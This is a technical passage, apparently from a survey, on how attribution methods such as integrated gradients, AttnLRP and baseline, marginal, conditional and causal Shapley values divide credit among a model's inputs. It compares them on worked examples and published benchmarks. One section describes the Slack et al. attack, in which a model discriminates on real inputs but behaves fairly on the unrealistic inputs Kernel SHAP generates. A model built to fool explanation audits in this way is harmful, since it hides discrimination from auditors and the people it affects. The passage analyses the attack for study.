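ReLUs cause the same problem for the Rescale rule. These two expressions are equal for all inputs:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

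ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, both expressions equal 1. The Rescale rule gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first expression, and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The chain rule holds exactly for slopes at a point but generally not for shares over a finite distance. This is why Sundararajan and colleagues, who required an attribution to depend only on the function, built theirs from gradients.

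According to the Kundaje Lab, the group behind DeepLIFT, the Deep SHAP software gives the credit for a maximum to either the entry that is largest in the actual input or the one that is largest in the baseline. It does this instead of using Shapley shares because the Max SHAP rule does not scale well. Scores of 5, 4 and 0 therefore get (5, 0, 0) again, not the (3, 2, 0) split from Lundberg and Lee's user study. For networks of linear layers and ReLUs, the software is identical to DeepLIFT with Rescale, so it also gives all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input. None of the three alternative packages that the lab recommends supports RevealCancel.

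### Attention and softmax

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use attention, which gives each word a weighted sum of vectors, called values, that come from other words. The weights are computed by applying softmax to a score for each of those words. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so a rule has to divide the credit for their product between them.

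*XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduces a method known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, so all the credit goes to the values. If attention selects a single word, that word gets credit for the information it supplies, but the words that led the network to select it get none.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send half of the credit to the values and half to the weights. This is the Shapley value of a product with a zero baseline. They then pass the weights' half back through the softmax. If zᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ that weight's credit, the score gets

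zᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Any credit left over goes to a constant, on the grounds that a softmax gives equal positive weights even when every score is zero.

The rule runs into saturation again when attention acts like a maximum. If one word has nearly all the attention weight, it also has nearly all the credit assigned to the weights, and the two terms in the brackets cancel. The scores then receive almost no credit, although they determined which word got the weight. The shares also depend on an arbitrary choice, because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged but changes the credit for each score.

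Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by removing words or image patches, once from most to least credit and once from least to most. The faithfulness score is the area between the two resulting curves, and a random order scores about zero.

| Method | Image classifier (ViT-B-16) | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
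| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the image classifier, AttnLRP also used a rule for linear layers that favours positive contributions and reduces noise. CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same rule, so most of the improvement there came from the rule rather than from the treatment of attention. Neither method used the rule on the language model, where AttnLRP's advantage is clearer.

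### Which version is better depends on the test

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for products gives different attributions depending on how the factors are grouped. For 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, computing (2 · 3) · 4 gives shares of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 · (3 · 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. Each factor's Shapley value for the whole product is 8. The paper also compares two versions of a simple trained attention network without softmax, with the same weights but a different order of multiplication. The two versions computed the same function on images of digits, but their AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79.

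You et al. also compared each method with removal scores on BERT, an older language model. On short film-review excerpts, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero on both. They conclude that passing credit through the softmax is a major source of error, especially in the middle and later layers.

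That conclusion depends on removal scores being the right standard, but removal scores give no credit to inputs that back each other up. A long review may well repeat its verdict, so removing one statement of it changes little. You et al.'s own results give some reason for doubt. On a test like the one Achtibat et al. used, removal scores got 3.14 on the full-length reviews, while AttnLRP got 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75. A method could therefore match removal scores more closely and still be worse at finding the words that matter together.

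Later work has mostly extended the rules to parts of the transformer that earlier versions did not cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations skipped the blocks between attention layers, so results for "LRP" from different papers may not be comparable. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds credit for a word's position in the text, which earlier rules left out. *RelP* (2025), which applies LRP's rules to patching experiments, treats attention weights as constants but splits the credit equally at multiplicative gates, where one signal scales another. Gradient times input would credit each signal at the gate with the whole product, counting it twice.

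*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches a rule to each elementary operation that the software records, instead of to each type of layer. This should make LRP easier to apply to new designs, but it also makes the shares depend more on how a programmer wrote the calculation.

Researchers still disagree about whether credit should flow through attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a new method, DAVE, that keeps these weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. The choice may matter little in some models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studies networks trained on gene activity and finds LRP the most faithful method on every design it tests. In one design, STATE, replacing AttnLRP with the fixed-weight rule hardly changed the ranking of genes, with a rank correlation of 0.999 when the ranking came from the same cell and 0.946 when it came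 from all cells.

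## What it means to leave an input out

An attribution compares a model's output with the output it would have given without some of its inputs. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so every method needs a rule for what to put in its place, and different rules give different shares of credit. Sarpong and Commey think this rule is often the most consequential choice a user makes when computing Shapley values.

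### Choosing a baseline

The simplest way to leave an input out is to replace it with a fixed baseline value, but the shares depend on the value chosen. For scores of 5 and 4, raising the second man's baseline from 0 to 3 lowers the first man's Shapley share from 3 to 1.5. With a baseline of (0, 4), the first man gets 1 and the second gets nothing, because the maximum is already 4 at the baseline and only the first man's score raises it.

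Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider this dependence on the baseline useful. Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who could still finish high school but cannot become younger. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. However, someone has to choose the baseline, readers have to keep it in mind, and sometimes no single choice is compelling.

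"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proves a uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Under some technical conditions, it is the only complete method that satisfies dummy, linearity, symmetry, independence from units and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input must not lower its share. Integrated gradients violates this for the minimum function. With a zero baseline and inputs of 1 and 3, the first input gets 1. Raising it to 4 raises the minimum to 3, but the first input's share falls to 0 because the second input is now smaller and gets all the credit. Under Baseline Shapley, the first input's share rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help with choosing one.

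### Averaging over many possible values

A method can compare the input with a whole dataset instead of a single baseline. The absent inputs then take random values, and v(S) is the average output. There are two common ways to draw those values.

- The marginal rule draws them regardless of the inputs that are present: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional rule draws them from cases in which the present inputs have their actual values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

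Here E is an average over the data, x_S holds the actual values of the inputs in S, and X_rest is a random draw of values for the others. When no input is present, both rules give the model's average output, so the shares add up to the difference between the output being explained and that average. The marginal rule gives the same result as computing Baseline Shapley with each case in the dataset as the baseline, then averaging.

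The two rules agree if the inputs are independent. Suppose two men each independently score 0 or 5 with equal chance, and the output is the higher score. The output is 5 in three cases out of four, so its average is 3.75. Now suppose the first man scores 5 and the second scores 0.

| Scores that are present | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.75 |
| The first man's 5 | 5 |
| The second man's 0 | 2.5 |
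| Both | 5 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = ½(5 − 3.75) + ½(5 − 2.5) = 1.875

φ₂ = ½(2.5 − 3.75) + ½(5 − 5) = −0.625

The loser's share is now negative, whereas with a zero baseline he would get nothing. In the baseline, the second man scores 5 half of the time, and his actual score of 0 rules out that help. If he also scores 5, the total to divide is still 1.25, but each man gets 0.625, a third of what the first man got before.

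The shares also depend on how likely each score is. If the second man scores 5 nine times out of ten, the average output is 4.75. His share for scoring 0 is now −1.125, and the first man's share falls to 1.375, although neither the model nor the two scores have changed. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing the probabilities can reverse the ranking of the inputs. Its example works like a lender who accepts anyone with at most one of three faults. Half of all applicants have the first fault and half have the second. If three quarters have the third, an applicant with no faults gets 0.25 for lacking the third and 0.19 for lacking each of the others. If only a quarter have it, the applicant gets 0.08 for lacking the third and 0.15 for lacking each of the others.

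In practice, users estimate these frequencies from a sample. Cifuentes and colleagues suggest reporting the range of shares that an input could get under all plausible frequencies. Finding that range is NP-complete even for decision trees, so a fast general algorithm probably does not exist. On a real dataset, they found that most rankings depended on the assumed frequencies, even when they looked only at the top three inputs.

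Averaging can also give unequal shares to inputs that a function treats alike. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the sum of two independent inputs that can each be 1 or 2. If the first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q, then at (2, 2) their shares are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, because the input further from its average moves the output further from the output's average. That seems right for an attribution that starts from the average. A user who expects equal values to get equal shares would do better with a fixed baseline that has equal values.

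Another choice is whether to draw the absent inputs together or separately. If the two men always get the same score, drawing their scores together gives an average maximum of 2.5, while drawing them separately gives 3.75. When both score 5, their shares therefore add up to 2.5 if the scores are drawn together and 1.25 if they are drawn separately.

### Four models that never disagree

The marginal and conditional rules give different results when one input carries information about another. Janzing and colleagues use a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. If the inputs are scores of 0 or 5, equally likely, the average output is 2.5. When both scores are 5, the output is 2.5 above average, and this is the credit to divide between the two inputs.

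Under the marginal rule, fixing x₂ at 5 while x₁ varies has no effect on the output, so x₁ gets all 2.5. Under the conditional rule, x₁ is 5 whenever x₂ is 5, so whichever input comes first in the order gets the whole 2.5. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 1.25.

The table adds three more models. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, all four give the same output in every case that can occur.

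| Model | Marginal shares | Conditional shares |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.5, 0 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 2.5 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 27.5, −25 | 1.25, 1.25 |

The conditional shares depend only on a model's outputs for data that can occur, while the marginal shares also depend on what its formula gives for combinations of inputs that cannot occur. Much of the dispute is about whether two models that differ only on those combinations should get different explanations.

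### The case for measuring effects on the model

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a person's income, from the number entered into the model. Income and education are related in the world, but anyone can change the income entry without changing the education entry, and the model's output depends only on the entries. They express this with Judea Pearl's do-operator, where do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside rather than observing that X has that value. Setting one entry has no effect on the others, so the others keep their usual joint distribution. This gives exactly the marginal rule, which requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world.

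This argument reverses the original account of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule is the right one, and that researchers who tried to improve on it were mistaken.

Their experiments add less than their argument does. They used linear models and took an input's correct share to be its coefficient times its difference from its average. For a linear model this is the marginal share, so marginal shares could differ from the standard only through sampling error. They came very close to it, both on simulated data and in models fitted to smartphone movement data, while conditional shares often did not.

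Sundararajan and Najmi object that under the conditional rule, the shares can meet the requirements for the value function v without meeting them for the model, because v also depends on the data. For example, the shares satisfy dummy with respect to v, but an input that doesn't affect the model's output can still get credit. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a sensitive attribute when it doesn't.

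Another of their examples is f = 100x + y, where (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising y always raises the output, but the conditional share of y is about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, so y = 0 gets credit for part of the much larger effect of x. Someone who read these shares as effects would conclude that raising y lowers the output. The marginal shares of y at the same points are about −0.67 and 0.33, which have the expected signs.

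Sundararajan and Najmi also found a practical problem with estimating the conditional averages directly from training data. If every value in a case is unique, fixing any one input leaves only that case to average over. The first input in each order then gets the whole change, so all inputs get equal shares whatever the model does. Their linear model, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, used only three of ten features. The conditional rule gave credit to the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten shares identical. Counting near matches as matches reduces the problem, but the shares then depend on how close a match has to be.

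They also argue that the conditional rule violates linearity, using an input of (5, 5) that is rare in the data, but this objection is weaker than it looks. In their example, y gets a credit of 22.5 from the model y² and none from the model x, in which it does not appear, but it gets 13.25 from the sum of the two models. The credits don't add up because the first two calculations each include only one input, while the last includes both. If every calculation includes both inputs, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires.

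### The case for staying with realistic data

The marginal rule combines values from different cases, and some of the combinations are impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which column x₃ is the product x₁ · x₂. To leave out x₃, the marginal rule keeps x₁ and x₂ and takes x₃ from another case, where the product was almost certainly different. The training data contained no such input, so the model's output there depends largely on how it happens to extrapolate.

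Kjersti Aas and colleagues made this objection in 2019. As Sarpong and Commey summarize it, the marginal rule can give implausibly large shares to highly correlated inputs, which matters in risk management. The shares of 27.5 and −25 in the table are an extreme case. Christopher Frye and colleagues later made a similar argument. In *InstaSHAP* (2025), Enouen and Liu conclude from this work that baseline and marginal methods put too much weight on a model's algebra and too little weight on the statistical structure of the data.

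It can also be useful to credit an input that a model does not use. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Philip Adler and colleagues, who argue that an input has indirect influence if the other inputs can predict it. For example, a lender could refuse people from certain neighbourhoods without ever recording their race. If an auditor added race to the list of inputs, the conditional rule would give it some credit, while the marginal rule would give it none. That credit is useful if the auditor wants to know whom the model disadvantages, but misleading if the auditor wants to know which inputs the model uses.

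### An attack that uses unrealistic inputs

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit the marginal rule. As Kumar and colleagues describe the attack, the model discriminates illegally on realistic inputs but behaves differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanation of a real decision makes the model look fair.

An idealized example shows how much such a model can hide. Suppose it has 20 inputs. One is a protected attribute that half of the applicants have, and the model refuses exactly those applicants. Another is a harmless yes-or-no attribute, also true of half of the applicants and unrelated to the first. The other 18 are detailed enough for the model to recognize any combination of inputs that doesn't belong to a real applicant. It refuses such a combination if it includes the harmless attribute, regardless of the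 protected one.

Suppose an applicant has the protected attribute but not the harmless one. If the model used the protected attribute for every input, the marginal rule would give that attribute a share of 0.5 and everything else nothing. With the trick, the protected attribute gets about 0.04, less than any of the 18 details. Both versions make the same decisions about real applicants.

The conditional rule never uses impossible combinations, so the trick doesn't affect it. But the rule wouldn't expose the discrimination in this example either. Any one of the 18 details identifies the applicant and therefore the decision, so the details get nearly all the credit and the protected attribute gets about 0.03.

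### What the conditional rule costs

With d inputs, the conditional rule needs a separate distribution for each of the 2^d possible sets of present inputs, and these distributions are rarely known. Aas and colleagues estimated them by assuming that the data followed a bell-shaped distribution or by giving more weight to similar cases, and Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the missing values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models already trained on many tables. The shares then also depend on this extra model, whose errors could look like properties of the model under study.

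The conditional rule also makes the shares depend on which columns someone includes, even if the model doesn't use them. In the earlier example from Kumar and colleagues, where an input C always equals B, adding C changes B's share as well as A's. Without C, B's share gives a weight of a half each to B's effect alone and its effect when A is present. With C, those weights fall to a third and a sixth. In general, neither B's new share nor the combined share of B and C equals B's old share.

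In the example of two independent men who score 5 and 0, the shares were 1.875 and −0.625. Under the conditional rule, adding a column that repeats the second man's score changes the shares to 2.08 for the first man and −0.42 for each copy. The copies' combined share is −0.83, compared with −0.625 before. The marginal rule gives a copy the model doesn't use a share of zero and leaves the other shares unchanged. But if someone retrains the model and it now computes max(A, B, C), the marginal shares become 1.67 for the first man and −0.21 for each copy. The predictions are the same in every case, but the conditional rule raises the first man's share when the copy is added, and the marginal rule lowers it when the retrained model uses the copy.

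Researchers have not settled on either rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional rule as standard, while Janzing and colleagues consider it a misconception. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) favours replacing the conditional averages with a different projection that also accounts for dependence. The name "SHAP" alone does not identify the rule used, and Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which rule produced them.

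### Adding a causal graph of the world

Neither rule accounts for which feature causes which. Several newer methods do, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose the first man coaches the second. The coach is equally likely to score 0 or 5. The pupil matches the coach's score three times out of four and gets the other score the rest of the time. Today both men score 0.

If the output is the higher score, its average is 3.125, so the shortfall to divide is also 3.125. If the output is the pupil's score alone, the shortfall is 2.5. The table gives the coach's share first and the pupil's second.

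| Method | Output is the pupil's score | Output is the higher score | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 2.5 | 1.56, 1.56 | A sample of data |
| Conditional | 0.63, 1.88 | 1.56, 1.56 | The distribution of absent inputs given present ones |
| Asymmetric | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.88, 1.25 | The same, and at least a partial causal order |
| Causal | 0.63, 1.88 | 2.19, 0.94 | The same, and the reason for any dependence the order leaves open |
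| Edge intervention | 1.25, 1.25 | 2.08, 1.04 | Every direct causal link, and the distribution of each input given its causes |

The marginal rule gives the coach no blame if the model uses only the pupil's score. The conditional rule gives the coach some, because a coach's 0 makes a pupil's 0 more likely. But it treats the inference from the pupil's score to the coach's the same way, so when the output is the higher score, it blames the two men equally, although the coach influences the pupil and not the reverse.

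### Asymmetric Shapley values

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, keep the conditional rule but average only over orders that put causes before their effects. Here that leaves one order, the coach before the pupil. Fixing the coach's 0 lowers the average maximum from 3.125 to 1.25, so the coach gets 1.88. Fixing the pupil's 0 then lowers it to 0, so the pupil gets 1.25.

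The method gives up symmetry, which makes it sensitive to causal links that have no effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The maximum has the same problem. For two independent men who score 5 and 0, the ordinary shares are 1.875 and −0.625. Declaring that the first man comes before the second changes the shares to 1.25 and 0, even though the scores and the model stay the same. The opposite order gives 2.5 and −1.25. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies the method to gene data, treats the symmetric and asymmetric versions as identical when the inputs are independent. That is true of an additive function, but not of a maximum if the restriction on the order still applies.

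A causal order also helps less with duplicates than Kumar and colleagues suggest. They write that if C is a copy of B and B causes C, A and B keep the shares they had before C was added. C does get nothing, but A and B keep their shares only if C must also come after A. If the only restriction is that B comes before C, A comes after B in two of the three remaining orders, compared with one of two without C. In the example with scores of 5 and 0, the first man's share therefore still rises from 1.875 to 2.08.

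### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues go back to using all orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Heskes and colleagues apply the do-operator to the features in the world, whereas Janzing and colleagues had applied it to the model's inputs, where setting one leaves the others unchanged. Setting the coach's score to 0 tends to lower the pupil's score too, and the average maximum falls to 1.25. Setting the pupil's score to 0 doesn't affect the coach's, so the average maximum falls only to 2.5. Averaging each score's contribution over both orders credits the coach with 2.19 and the pupil with 0.94.

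Each share can then be split into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when an input's actual value replaces its random one and the other absent inputs keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the change in the output when that distribution shifts in response. Marginal shares contain only direct effects, so they give no credit to root causes that act entirely through other inputs.

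The main demonstration uses bike rentals in Washington, D.C., where the season affects the temperature and both may affect rentals. Heskes and colleagues compare two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal shares are nearly the same for the two days, with most of the credit going to temperature. Asymmetric shares give most of the credit to the season. Causal shares give credit to both, and they reflect the fact that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December.

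This is a sensible explanation of why rentals were high or low. It is less clear that it explains the model, which might predict the same rentals for both days because it hardly uses the date. Heskes and colleagues argue that their shares match how people assign causes, but they did not test this, and they call for user studies.

The method doesn't need a complete causal graph. A user can put the inputs into ordered groups and state whether the inputs within each group affect each other or share a hidden cause. This statement matters because the data may look the same either way. Setting one input changes the other if they affect each other, but not if they only share a hidden cause. Asymmetric conditional shares do not distinguish between the two cases.

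### do-Shapley values and an exact algorithm

Causal Shapley values explain a model's prediction. do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, apply the same formula to the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Suppose the men's profit is the higher of their scores, but a model predicts it from the pupil's score alone. Causal Shapley values would divide the model's shortfall into 0.63 and 1.88, while do-Shapley values would divide the real shortfall into 2.19 and 0.94. The do-Shapley values don't describe what the model does, and they require a causal model that includes the outcome.

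Computing either kind of value normally requires evaluating every set of inputs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of evaluations by finding sets that must have the same value. If the coach could affect the profit only through the pupil, setting the pupil's score would make the coach's score irrelevant, and v(pupil) would equal v(both). The algorithm uses the causal graph to group such sets and evaluates each group once. It works backwards from the full set, removing one input at a time, so it never lists every subset.

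For d inputs, the number of groups ranges from about d to 2^d. If 20 inputs form a single chain that ends at the outcome, there are about 20 groups, compared with more than a million subsets. If every input also affects the outcome directly, no set is redundant and the algorithm saves no evaluations. This happens with a maximum in which each person's score counts directly, including the coach's and the pupil's. On causal graphs learned from real tables, Witter and colleagues found that the number usually lay between these extremes. When there are too many groups to evaluate, they offer an estimator that evaluates a limited number of distinct groups and becomes exact once that number includes them all.

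Witter and colleagues also simplify a check that has to come before the calculation. If a hidden factor affects both an input and the outcome, the observed data may be compatible with several different effects of setting that input. Earlier users had to check every set of inputs for this problem and might discover it only after a long calculation. Witter and colleagues prove that checking each input on its own is enough. The check assumes the graph is correct, though, so if an arrow is wrong, the calculation would still produce exact values, but for the wrong causal model.

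### Edge intervention

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects to both the asymmetric and the causal versions. In the asymmetric version, the coach always comes first, so the coach can't get credit for an effect that appears only once the pupil's score is fixed. In the causal version, fixing the pupil's score at the start gives the pupil credit for something that partly came from the coach.

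DAG-SHAP divides credit among the arrows of the causal graph. The example's three arrows run from coach to pupil, from coach to output, and from pupil to output. Fixing an arrow sets only the value that passes along it. The arrow into the pupil must be fixed before the arrow out, which leaves three orders. In two of them the coach gets 1.88, as in the asymmetric version. In the third, the pupil's arrow to the output comes before the coach's, so the coach's 0 removes the last chance of a 5 and the coach gets 2.5. The coach's average is 2.08, and the pupil's is 1.04. If the output is the pupil's score alone, the coach's direct arrow has no effect, and the result matches the asymmetric version.

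Sun and colleagues give their own example with a maximum. The first input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is the first plus another random number between 0 and 1. The inputs' actual values are 1 and 2. They report shares of 3/4 and 5/4 for the causal version and 3/2 and 1/2 for theirs, and they argue that the first input deserves more because it also affects the second. But the second input is never below the first, so the maximum always equals the second input. Their calculation also starts from an output of 0, while the method's definition starts from the average output, which is 1 here. Starting from the average, edge intervention and the asymmetric version both give each input 1/2.

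Their experiments have a similar weakness. Edge intervention came closest to a benchmark on simulated data and two income datasets. On one of the income datasets, its average error was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal Shapley values. Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting each input with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computing asymmetric causal shares for the copies and adding them up. Because each copy has one arrow, dividing credit among the copies is the same as dividing it among the arrows. The benchmark therefore assumes edge intervention's answer, so a low error mainly shows that the software computes edge intervention as defined.

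## Credit for combinations of inputs

All the methods so far give credit only to single inputs, so they must divide up effects that no single input produces. Their results for the maximum differ mostly because they divide these effects differently. The alternative is to give combinations of inputs their own credit.

Shapley's uniqueness proof already used amounts of this kind, the dividends, which appear only when all the members of a set are present. To find a set's dividend, take the output for the set and subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. This works out to a sum with alternating signs, a calculation called inclusion and exclusion:

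a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where T runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set. For a single input, the dividend is the score from adding it alone. For two inputs, it is their interaction.

In the 5-4-0 example, the dividends of the three men are 5, 4 and 0, the dividend of the first two together is −4, and all the others are zero. The dividends inside any group add up to that group's profit. The first two men, for instance, earn 5 + 4 − 4 = 5.

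Splitting each dividend equally among its members, as in that proof, gives the Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ a(S)/|S|

where S runs over the sets that contain i. Half of the −4 goes to each man, which leaves 5 − 2 = 3 and 4 − 2 = 2. Integrated gradients in effect charges the whole −4 to the second man, and Aggregated Positive Interactions ignores it.

### A maximum as a sum of minimums

The dividends of a maximum follow a simple pattern. Suppose that no input is negative and every baseline is zero. Pick a level t, and let rᵢ be 1 if input i reaches that level and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum reaches the level unless every input falls short, so whether it does is given by

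1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

Multiplying this out gives the sum of all the r's, minus all the products of two, plus all the products of three, and so on. Each product is 1 exactly when the smallest of its inputs reaches the level. Adding up over all levels therefore turns each product into a minimum. For three inputs,

max(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − min(x₁, x₂) − min(x₁, x₃) − min(x₂, x₃) + min(x₁, x₂, x₃)

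The same argument works for any subset of the inputs, so these terms are the dividends. A set's dividend is its smallest score, with a plus sign if the set has an odd number of members and a minus sign if even. With scores of 5, 4 and 3, the dividends are 5, 4 and 3 for the individual men, −4, −3 and −3 for the pairs, and 3 for all three together. The first man's Shapley share is 5 − 4/2 − 3/2 + 3/3 = 2.5.

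### What single-input scores leave out

In an online forum post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. They split a function of two inputs into four parts: its average, the effect of the first input when the second is averaged out, the effect of the second when the first is averaged out, and whatever is left, which is the interaction. For a product x · y, the interaction is

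(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) − cov(x, y)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and cov is the covariance. It measures how far the two inputs depart from their averages together, beyond what is usual in the data.

In the earlier example of two independent men who score 5 and 0, the average maximum is 3.75. The first man's 5 adds 1.25 and the second man's 0 subtracts 1.25, so the interaction must add 1.25 to reach the actual maximum of 5. With a zero baseline, the interaction between the same two scores is zero. Credit for combinations, like individual shares, therefore depends on how leaving an input out is defined.

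Their main example is a program that decides whether a sentence is in French. Replacing any one word with an English word hardly changes the answer, so every word scores about zero on its own, but replacing all the words changes the answer completely. They suggest a check that takes little computation, removing several inputs together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects. If the two figures match, either the inputs don't interact or their interactions cancel out.

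The argument is right about removal scores but less so about the Shapley value, which divides interactions among the inputs instead of omitting them. Still, someone who adds up Shapley shares to predict the effect of a group of inputs makes the assumption that MacLeod and colleagues warn about.

### Stopping at pairs

A function of 20 inputs has more than a million dividends, so several methods give credit only to sets up to a chosen size, called the order. Each method then needs a rule for handling the dividends of larger sets.

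An older method, the Shapley interaction index, averages each set's interaction over the orders in which inputs can arrive. It isn't complete: in the 5-4-0 example, it gives the men their Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0 and the first pair −4, for a total of 1 instead of 5. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that the older index can also hide interactions. When three people vote by majority, it takes two votes to win, yet the index is zero for every pair and −2 for all three together.

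Completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity all have natural versions for sets. But as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out, these requirements single out one method only at order 1, where they give the Shapley value. At higher orders, a method needs something more, and three methods make different choices:

- Shapley-Taylor gives every set below the chosen order its own dividend and nothing else. It splits each larger dividend equally among the sets of the chosen size inside it.
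- Faith-Shap picks the credits that best predict the output for every group of inputs. It uses the same weighted squared error that Lundberg and Lee used for single inputs.
- The n-Shapley values, from Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest sets and adjust the credits of smaller sets until the total is right.

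In the 5-4-0 example, all three methods at order 2 credit the men with 5, 4 and 0 and the pair of the first two men with −4, because the dividend for all three men together is zero. The methods differ when four men all score 5, so that any group with at least one man earns $5. The table shows the credits at order 2 for this case and the profit they predict for groups of different sizes.

| Method | Each man | Each pair | One man | Two men | Three men | All four |
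|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (order 1) | 1.25 | none | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 5 | −2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| n-Shapley | 3.75 | −1.67 | 3.75 | 5.83 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Faith-Shap | 3.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

Assigning credit to pairs helps a good deal, but no set of credits for individuals and pairs alone can give the right value for every group. Shapley-Taylor is exact for one man but 2.5 too high for groups of two or three. Faith-Shap spreads its errors more evenly across groups, as its definition requires.

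Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor scores small sets only by what they do alone. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.2 through friction, so all 11 together earn 11 − 55 · 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives zero to every person and every pair, although a group of five would earn 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 that define the example.

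An example from Dhamdhere and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. Three inputs each add 1, and having all three adds a further c. Shapley-Taylor gives each input 1 and each pair c/3. The n-Shapley values of order 2 instead adjust the single credits to fit the Shapley interaction index, which gives each pair c/2 and each input 1 − c/6. (The paper gives 1 − c/3, but then the credits would not sum to 3 + c.) With c = 12, every input then has a credit of −1, although none of them ever lowers the output. Faith-Shap gives the same numbers, since it agrees with n-Shapley at order 2 when there are three inputs. Shapley-Taylor is therefore better for finding what an input does by itself, while Faith-Shap is better for predicting the output for other groups of inputs.

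Redundancy also appeared when Dhamdhere and colleagues tried their method on trained models. In a random forest that predicts Boston house prices, most of the influential pairs were substitutes, with an interaction of the opposite sign to their separate effects. They suspect this is because the features are correlated. In a network that scores film reviews, one interaction captured the negation in a review saying that fans "won't be disappointed" and amounted to 78% of the total change in score. For text, they saved time by using integrated gradients to choose a few influential words and computing interactions only among those. That shortcut is risky for redundant inputs, because integrated gradients can give no credit to an input that is only slightly smaller than the largest.

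### When single shares are enough

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of terms that each involve at most n inputs, all three methods agree at order n and recover those terms. At order 1, Shapley values therefore recover the terms of an additive model, even when those terms are nonlinear.

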